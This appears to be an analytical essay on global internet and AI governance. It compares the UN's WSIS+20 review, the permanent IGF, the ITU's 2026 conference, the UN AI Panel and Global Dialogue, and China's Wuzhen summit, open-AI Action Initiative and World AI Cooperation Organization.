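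In paragraph 99, states made the IGF a permanent forum of the UN. This was the review's largest decision and its least disputed, and every draft included it. The General Assembly had previously renewed the forum's mandate for fixed periods, most recently for ten years in 2015, so governments that disliked the forum could threaten to let it lapse.

### The dispute over a governmental segment

Late in the review, the argument was about whether governments should have a part of the IGF to themselves. The second revision, dated December 3, had no such provision (United Nations, 2025). The draft issued ten days later included a request that the forum work on establishing "a segment aimed at facilitating dialogue amongst governments", which other stakeholders could attend (United Nations, 2025).

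According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, supporters thought a segment would get governments talking to each other about digital policy, and some saw it as an answer to the call for enhanced cooperation. They also had a practical point, since ministers from developing countries have little reason to travel to a meeting of several thousand people without an organized way to meet their counterparts.

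Opponents feared that the segment would change the nature of the forum. If governments began to negotiate among themselves, companies and civil society would become observers, and the "messages" from other sessions might matter less. CADE countered that the IGF already has separate tracks for particular groups, such as members of parliament, and that these have not made it a parliamentary body.

In the adopted paragraph 101, states dropped the word "segment" and called on the forum to work on "establishing and facilitating a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". The wording on other groups also changed slightly, from a segment "open to" them in the earlier draft to a dialogue that includes their participation.

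Nobody knows yet how much difference this will make. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), an analysis by a group that campaigns for human rights in digital policy, said that whether the dialogue would add anything to the IGF's existing work for parliamentarians would depend on implementation. If the organizers schedule one ministerial round table and let everyone speak, paragraph 101 will have changed very little. An annual meeting of ministers with its own agenda and its own agreed statement would be closer to what the supporters of a segment wanted.

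### Where the governments stood

The G77 and China, the bloc of developing countries that often negotiates jointly at the UN, had set out its aims in July in *The WSIS+20 Submission, G-77 & China Inputs* (2025). It asked for a digital governance model "under the leadership of the United Nations" and a text that reaffirmed the central role of governments. It also wanted states to formalize enhanced cooperation and the IGF to become permanent. The bloc was not asking to exclude non-governmental participants, since it described enhanced cooperation as requiring "structured multistakeholder collaboration".

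On the day of adoption, Iraq, speaking for the bloc, regretted that the language on dialogue among governments "has been weakened", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). Iran's delegate went further, complaining that the resolution treats the IGF as a substitute for enhanced cooperation rather than a complement to it, and so leaves the promise of Tunis "undefined and unimplemented". This fairly describes the combined effect of paragraphs 91, 92 and 99.

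India, a member of the same bloc, welcomed both the multistakeholder sentence and the permanent IGF, but wanted a clearer statement that states have the primary role in global decisions. The bloc's members hold a range of views that its common statements don't show, and China's name on those statements doesn't mean that the members support the Chinese position. Most of Iraq's statement was about other issues, including finance, sanctions and the different responsibilities of rich and poor countries.

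Global Partners Digital reported that the European Union and others wanted to protect the multistakeholder principles and supported a permanent IGF. Of the main parties, the EU probably came closest to getting what it wanted on internet governance.

The American position was odder. The US delegate told the Assembly that the United States "strongly supports a multi-stakeholder model" and that it had "serious reservations" about international organizations setting standards that legitimize international governance of the internet. The delegation opposed the resolution's references to the Global Digital Compact, even though the sentence that most favors the multistakeholder side comes almost word for word from the Compact. The United States dissociated itself from any language contrary to its views but didn't call for a vote, so the text passed by consensus.

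The US delegate also praised the multistakeholder model because it "preserves sovereignty". In 2025 the US government treated sovereignty as a reason to keep the UN out, while the Chinese ministry uses it to argue for rules made at the UN.

### A victory for multilateralism?

The RCC, a Russian-led association of the communications authorities of former Soviet states, published its own account of the result on December 25. It wrote in *WSIS+20 Review Concludes as UN General Assembly Adopts Final Resolution by Consensus* (2025) that the resolution "advocates for consolidating a multilateral approach to Internet governance".

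Taken literally, this claim is wrong. States used "multi-stakeholder" in paragraph 91 and removed "multilateral" during drafting. The mistake may come from translation, because the usual Russian word for "multilateral" means "many-sided", and some writers use it for both ideas. The claim is also a single line in a longer summary, made without any supporting argument. Russia's delegate in New York, who distanced his government from paragraphs 77, 78 and 119, raised no objection to paragraph 91.

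A better argument for the RCC's reading would start with the procedure. Only states negotiated and adopted the resolution, and they can revise it in 2035. Paragraph 4 reaffirms the sovereign equality of all states. States also made the IGF permanent "in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures", which brought part of its staffing under a budget that only they approve. The main forum of the multistakeholder model therefore depends on governments more than before, at least for money, although this does not make internet governance multilateral.

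The UN Secretariat estimated that paragraphs 99 and 103 would require only about $1.43 million for additional activities, of which almost $1.27 million was for the department that houses the IGF's secretariat. The total included six posts. The Secretariat warned that it could carry out the work only if it had enough cash. This was a real concern because the UN has been short of cash for several years, as member states pay late or not in full. The Secretariat said it would present the needs for 2027 and later years in the regular budget proposals.

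In paragraph 103, states asked the Secretary-General for a proposal on sustainable long-term funding during a session that ran until September 2026. The December 3 draft had specified a mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions, but negotiators removed this within ten days. A forum that depends on voluntary contributions answers to its donors, who have mostly been Western governments and technology organizations. Core funding would spread the cost across all member states and give each a say in the budget.

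### The ITU

States that prefer the multilateral model can also pursue it in the ITU, where each member state has one vote. Companies and other bodies can join the ITU's technical sectors but cannot vote at its highest conference. The union coordinates radio frequencies, satellite orbits and technical standards, and has long sought a role in internet policy. A report on its internet activities (ITU, 2026) lists a standing resolution on its role in "the management of Internet resources, including domain names and addresses".

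The ITU also has a working group on international internet policy, which presented a four-year report to the ITU's Council in 2026, according to the agenda in ITU's *Inaugural Plenary Meeting* (2026). Only member states can join the group. Others can comment during its open consultations, but governments discuss the comments and draw the conclusions. An engineer who runs a root server can speak on equal terms with a minister at an IGF session, but can only submit a paper to the working group. Governments that think public policy belongs to states would consider this arrangement appropriate.

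Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer, led the ITU from 2015 to 2022, while the Wuzhen Summit grew from a new conference into a standing organization. A secretary-general can lend an organization prestige and attention, but member states decide what the ITU does. Only they can submit proposals to its Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets its mandate every four years. The WIC has no states among its members, so if the Chinese government wants the ITU to have a larger role in internet governance, it has to submit the proposal itself.

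The first ITU plenipotentiary conference after resolution 80/173 took place in Doha in November 2026. Beforehand, the Internet Society, a non-profit group that promotes an open internet, asked whether governments would respect the multistakeholder commitment they had just made in New York or use the ITU to get around it. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) treated this as a central question for the meeting. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, some proposals to the conference concerned the security of the domain name system, internet identifiers and the economics of connecting networks.

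Governments also disagreed about the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on international telephone and data traffic. When they last revised it, in Dubai in 2012, 89 states signed, including China and Russia. Another 55, including the United States, declined, largely because of provisions that touched on the internet. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) reported that Belarus, Tajikistan, two Russian telecoms companies and the RCC itself were among those that submitted ideas for the next steps in revising the treaty to an ITU expert group in January 2026. Before Doha, some proposals called for new treaty negotiations and others for an end to the whole review.

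Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. They agreed to strengthen submarine cables and other networks, make internet access cheaper and develop technical standards for AI. CircleID reported on November 28 that the ITU had not explained in its closing announcement what members had decided about domain names, identifiers or the treaty, and that only authorized ITU users could open the provisional Final Acts.

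## AI governance at Wuzhen and at the UN

ICANN already ran the domain name system when governments argued about it, but AI had no equivalent body. A UN advisory group found in 2024 that governments, companies and international organizations had adopted hundreds of guides and principles for AI, but that no representative global framework connected them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that only a few states participated consistently in the most important of these efforts. The UN and the WIC therefore had more freedom to create new bodies for AI than either had ever had for the internet.

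### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, states promised to create two bodies on AI within the UN. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance would bring governments and other stakeholders together to discuss policy.

The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General drew up a list from applicants to an open call, and the Assembly appointed the people on it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff can't serve, and members have to disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the Panel summarizes the evidence in a report without prescribing policy. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by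 line, but they have no such power over the AI panel's reports.

The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US delegation called the Panel UN overreach, much as it had objected to international standard-setting during the WSIS review two months earlier. Wang Jian, the director of Zhijiang Lab and one of the two Chinese members, is also the chief chair of the WIC's AI committee, according to China Daily (2025).

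States scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the ITU's annual AI for Good Summit, and its second for New York in 2027. Companies, researchers and civil society can take part with governments. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who write a summary of the discussion.

Under these rules the Geneva meeting could produce a co-chairs' summary but no binding agreement. Anything closer to a negotiated result must wait for the second Dialogue, whose co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will inform a review of the Compact. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

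### Which model do they follow?

Asking who decides at each stage is a more useful way to classify both bodies than asking who created them. States created both, but they also created the IGF, so by that test the IGF would be multilateral too.

At the IGF, all stakeholder groups help set the programme, and governments do not negotiate alone afterwards. In the Dialogue, non-governmental groups contribute their views, which the co-chairs then take into consultations among governments.

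Natorski found the same pattern in earlier AI diplomacy. He argues that the number of groups taking part can make the line between states and everyone else look blurred, but states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiations and how to carry out the results. His account ends in mid-2025, just before the Assembly settled the Dialogue's rules, but it fits the Dialogue well, since the Dialogue is a multilateral process with wide participation.

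The Panel, an expert body, is harder to classify. States appoint its members but can't edit their reports, and the members don't represent companies or campaign groups either. The Panel's influence will depend on whether governments use those reports.

### The WIC's committee and reports

The WIC set up its Specialized Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2024 as the first of its professional branches. The committee has three programs. John Higgins, a former head of the European digital industry's trade association, DIGITALEUROPE, co-leads the program on standards. In a lecture summarized in *AI Technology Trends and Inclusive Development* (World Internet Conference, 2026), he named fragmented governance and inconsistent regional rules as pressing problems, and called for trusted standards and "technological sovereignty", a phrase that European officials also use. Victor Hou, a Cisco executive,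 is a vice-chair of the committee (World Internet Conference, 2026).

These are real posts for foreigners, but Wang, the chief chair, has close ties to two of the WIC's Chinese founders. He runs Zhijiang Lab and started Alibaba's cloud business.

The WIC also publishes research on AI governance. Its 2024 report covered security risks, capacity-building and improving global mechanisms, according to the contents list in China Daily's *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024). In April 2026, eight think tanks presented work at a WIC summit in Hong Kong on AI topics including open-source ecosystems, evaluation methods and safety, according to BCCCI's *WIC Think Tank Cooperation Program releases research outcomes at 2026 Asia-Pacific Summit* (2026).

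ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing AI models, wrote the World Internet Conference's report on open source. In its summary, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026) describes a shift "from adoption to core contribution" as China's open-source community goes global. That may well be right, since developers in many countries use Chinese models. But Alibaba releases some of the most popular of those models, so the report is a company's view of its own field. The UN panel may turn out to be no better informed, but its rules limit how much any one employer can shape a report.

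### The summit of November 2026

Ten of the 27 sub-forums at the 2026 Wuzhen Summit had AI or a similar term in their names, and six dealt directly with governance, according to The Paper's *从两个视角，盘点2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (2026). For the first time, the organizers let the public book places at some activities online. This made the summit a little more open, though the public still had no say in the programme.

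The ministers from nearly 20 countries discussed "people-centered AI development", according to Science and Technology Daily, which reported no joint text. Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister, said at the opening that the summit "showcases a way of common governance", according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). Her praise was notable because she belongs to the government of an EU country, and the EU had defended the multistakeholder model in New York.

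In *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*, Tao and Yin (2026) reported that Premier Li Qiang promised China would respect other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns while opposing a "digital iron curtain". He did not name the United States in the reported passages, but he was probably referring to measures such as American limits on advanced chip exports. In *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026) ("Jointly building a global open-source AI ecosystem"), a commentator on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, more bluntly accused certain countries of trying to monopolize chips, training data and computing power. The commentator also complained about companies that restrict where people may use their models.

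The complaint has some merit for developers outside the richest countries. Xinhua cites Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, who built an AI system that gives farmers weather and farming advice in local languages. He used Alibaba's open-source model Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt.

But Li was talking about trade in technology, not the flow of information. A government can share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and still block foreign news sites.

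### How the speakers handled safety

The speakers were fairly candid about the risks of open models. An engineer from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, said that open release can magnify safety problems, and that colleagues were responding by analysing models and limiting some of their abilities, according to 赵 (2026), in *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*. Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on Qwen, explained why open models are harder to control:

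- A company can repair a closed model on its own servers, but it can't recall an open one after people have downloaded it.
- An open model lacks the outer filters that a company can put around a closed one, so its safety depends on how the company trained it, and other developers may get around its safeguards.
- Open release spreads AI faster.

These problems also complicate the link between open AI and sovereignty. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't depend on a foreign supplier that could switch it off. But the government can't easily control who else inside its borders runs the model, or how they change it.

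Higgins told the summit that safety could not depend on luck or on a few leading scholars. He called for common evaluations, tests that countries can share, and certificates recognized across borders, The Paper reported. This was the most concrete governance proposal reported from the event, but the WIC would find it hard to carry out alone because it cannot make regulators accept a certificate.

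*让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (龚, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hu Naying, a safety researcher at a Chinese government-backed institute, proposed that the ITU and similar bodies write the technical standards while Wuzhen brings different groups together to build consensus. The chair of the ITU's study group on security said he hoped Wuzhen would do more to coordinate standards. Under both ideas, the WIC would supplement the ITU's work.

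### The Action Initiative

On November 4 the WIC released its main text on AI, the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. The initiative has 18 proposals under four headings. Chinese press accounts give the headings and the general argument but describe only a few of the proposals.

The first heading is "advancing openness and development". According to The Paper, the drafters treat openness as public infrastructure for AI and as the starting point for governing it. They use "openness" to mean more than publishing code. They argue that computing power, data and talent are so concentrated that only a few countries and companies can develop foundation models, the large models on which others build, and that this could open a new digital divide. To address this, they ask countries to share pools of computing power and high-quality datasets and to set up a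 seed fund for open-source projects, according to 财联社's *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026). The article mentions no sums or contributors.

The known commitment under "safeguarding security and trustworthiness" is to give development and security equal weight. The accounts of the text do not mention any safety test, threshold for dangerous abilities or duty to report accidents.

The third section, "participating in dialogue and governance", is addressed to governments, international organizations, technology companies, technical communities and the public. This list is close to a multistakeholder one, but it does not specify who would make decisions. The section calls for a "fair and reasonable" global governance system based on consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits, which is standard Chinese diplomatic language.

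The last heading is "upholding mutual benefit and inclusiveness". The proposal to help Global South countries develop their own applications on open models seems to belong under it.

The reports' descriptions of the Initiative don't mention the UN or sovereignty, though the full list of proposals may deal with both, most likely under the third heading. The reports also don't name any drafters or signatories, or mention a vote. The Paper reports only that the WIC's secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, presented the Initiative at the closing press conference as an outcome of the summit.

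Its drafters probably started from a speech about AI that Xi Jinping gave at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), he called for openness and innovation-driven development, secure and controllable AI, inclusiveness, and solidarity in improving global governance. The four headings cover nearly the same ground, with the last two in reverse order, though the themes are common enough that this could be a coincidence.

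### How the two sets of texts compare

States at the UN had already endorsed open AI models, with conditions. In paragraph 17 of its December 2025 WSIS review, the General Assembly counted them among "digital public goods" if they adhere to privacy and other applicable international laws, standards and best practices. The UN and the WIC differ mainly in emphasis. The UN lists open models alongside items such as open data and open standards, while the WIC builds its whole approach to AI around openness.

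The UN has done more than the WIC to create a procedure for AI safety. In paragraph 13 of the same resolution, states recognized that new technologies bring risks "some of which are not yet fully known" and that humans must oversee these technologies. States now have a panel that reports on those risks every year. The WIC has a committee and a yearly discussion, in which companies that build open models can describe technical problems in more detail than diplomats usually do.

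Capacity-building means helping countries gain the skills, data and computers to use AI. The WIC and the UN both favour it but have little money for it. In the Compact, states asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of financing it. The WIC's ideas for a seed fund and shared computing pools are more specific, and would matter a good deal if a government or company paid for them.

Neither the WIC nor the UN's AI bodies can enforce rules on AI. The Panel's reports, the Dialogue's summaries and the WIC's 18 proposals have effect only if governments and companies choose to act on them. Both sides therefore have less power over AI than ICANN has over domain names.

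Sovereignty is much more prominent in the Chinese government's own AI policy. In its *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023) ("Global AI Governance Initiative"), the foreign ministry wrote that suppliers of AI must respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and obey their laws. It also opposed using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. As with the Compact, the government took the contentious points to the UN itself, submitting this text to a UN commission in November 2025, according to UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

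### Li Junhua at Wuzhen

Li Junhua, who heads the UN department that houses the IGF's secretariat, spoke at the summit's opening. According to 赵, he called for strong multistakeholder mechanisms of internet governance and for responsible innovation that protects vulnerable users, the integrity of information and human rights.

This looks like ordinary cooperation. The UN works with all its member states, and Li used a speech at a Chinese government event to defend the model behind the IGF. Chinese news sites printed both "multistakeholder" and "human rights". The WIC had already held a session at the IGF in 2025, where Li spoke. Other UN bodies also take part in WIC events. The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that the head of the China office of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, told the Hong Kong summit in April that humans must stay in control of decisions.

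A critic would say that Li lent the summit legitimacy it had not earned. The organizers could show a senior UN official beside the Chinese premier at an event whose programme they controlled, without adopting any of the IGF's procedures. Xinhua's English report, written for foreign readers, quoted Li on technology that "serves all humanity" but left out his references to multistakeholder mechanisms and human rights. The suspicion is stronger because he is a former Chinese ambassador to Italy and Chinese nationals have led the department since 2007. However, UN officials are barred from taking instructions from any government, and his reported remarks were closer to the language of the WSIS review than to the Chinese foreign ministry's position.

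Both readings are plausible, since Li argued for the multistakeholder model but also helped the hosts by attending. The reported text of the Action Initiative shows no sign that his speech influenced it, but the organizers had presumably finished drafting it before he arrived.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created a separate organization for states, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, according to the Shanghai government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The conference is a yearly Shanghai event with no formal connection to the WIC. Representatives of 29 countries had signed documents for the organization in Shanghai by November 2026, according to the Qiushi commentary, which describes it as the first intergovernmental organization for AI.

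The main difference from the WIC is that the new organization's members are governments. They could commit themselves to shared projects or rules, depending on the powers its charter gives it. The WIC's members are institutions, companies and individuals, which can't make such commitments on their governments' behalf. The WIC has more than 240 members from nearly 50 countries and regions, according to the same commentary, up from the 190 in the WIC's own count.

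The new organization also has a narrower purpose than the WIC, dealing only with AI, while the WIC covers everything from e-commerce to cultural heritage. Supporters mostly describe it as a way to help countries catch up. 龚 and colleagues reported that a Nicaraguan telecommunications official in Wuzhen praised it as a platform for exchanging knowledge, training specialists and developing new technology. The president of Kazakhstan expects more, saying it would "profoundly shape the future landscape of global AI governance", according to Xinhua's *World leaders champion AI development for good purposes, shared benefits* (2026).

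The new organization's founders have not openly set it against the UN. China linked its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025) to delivering on the UN's Global Digital Compact. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that China had fully supported the Compact. Still, the organization could compete with the UN for the attention of developing countries, especially if China pays for their training and computing power while the UN is still looking for donors.

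The organization is at an early stage. Its founding agreement has 29 signatories, far fewer than the 117 states that voted to appoint the UN panel, and governments often have to ratify such agreements at home before they take effect.

The more immediate effect on the WIC may be within China. In 2026 Xi spoke in Shanghai to an audience that included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and Guterres. In September he proposed an open-source AI initiative to the BRICS group of emerging economies. Li Qiang and the ministers took part at Wuzhen. When the Chinese government wants commitments on AI from other states, it now has an organization other than the WIC that they can join.
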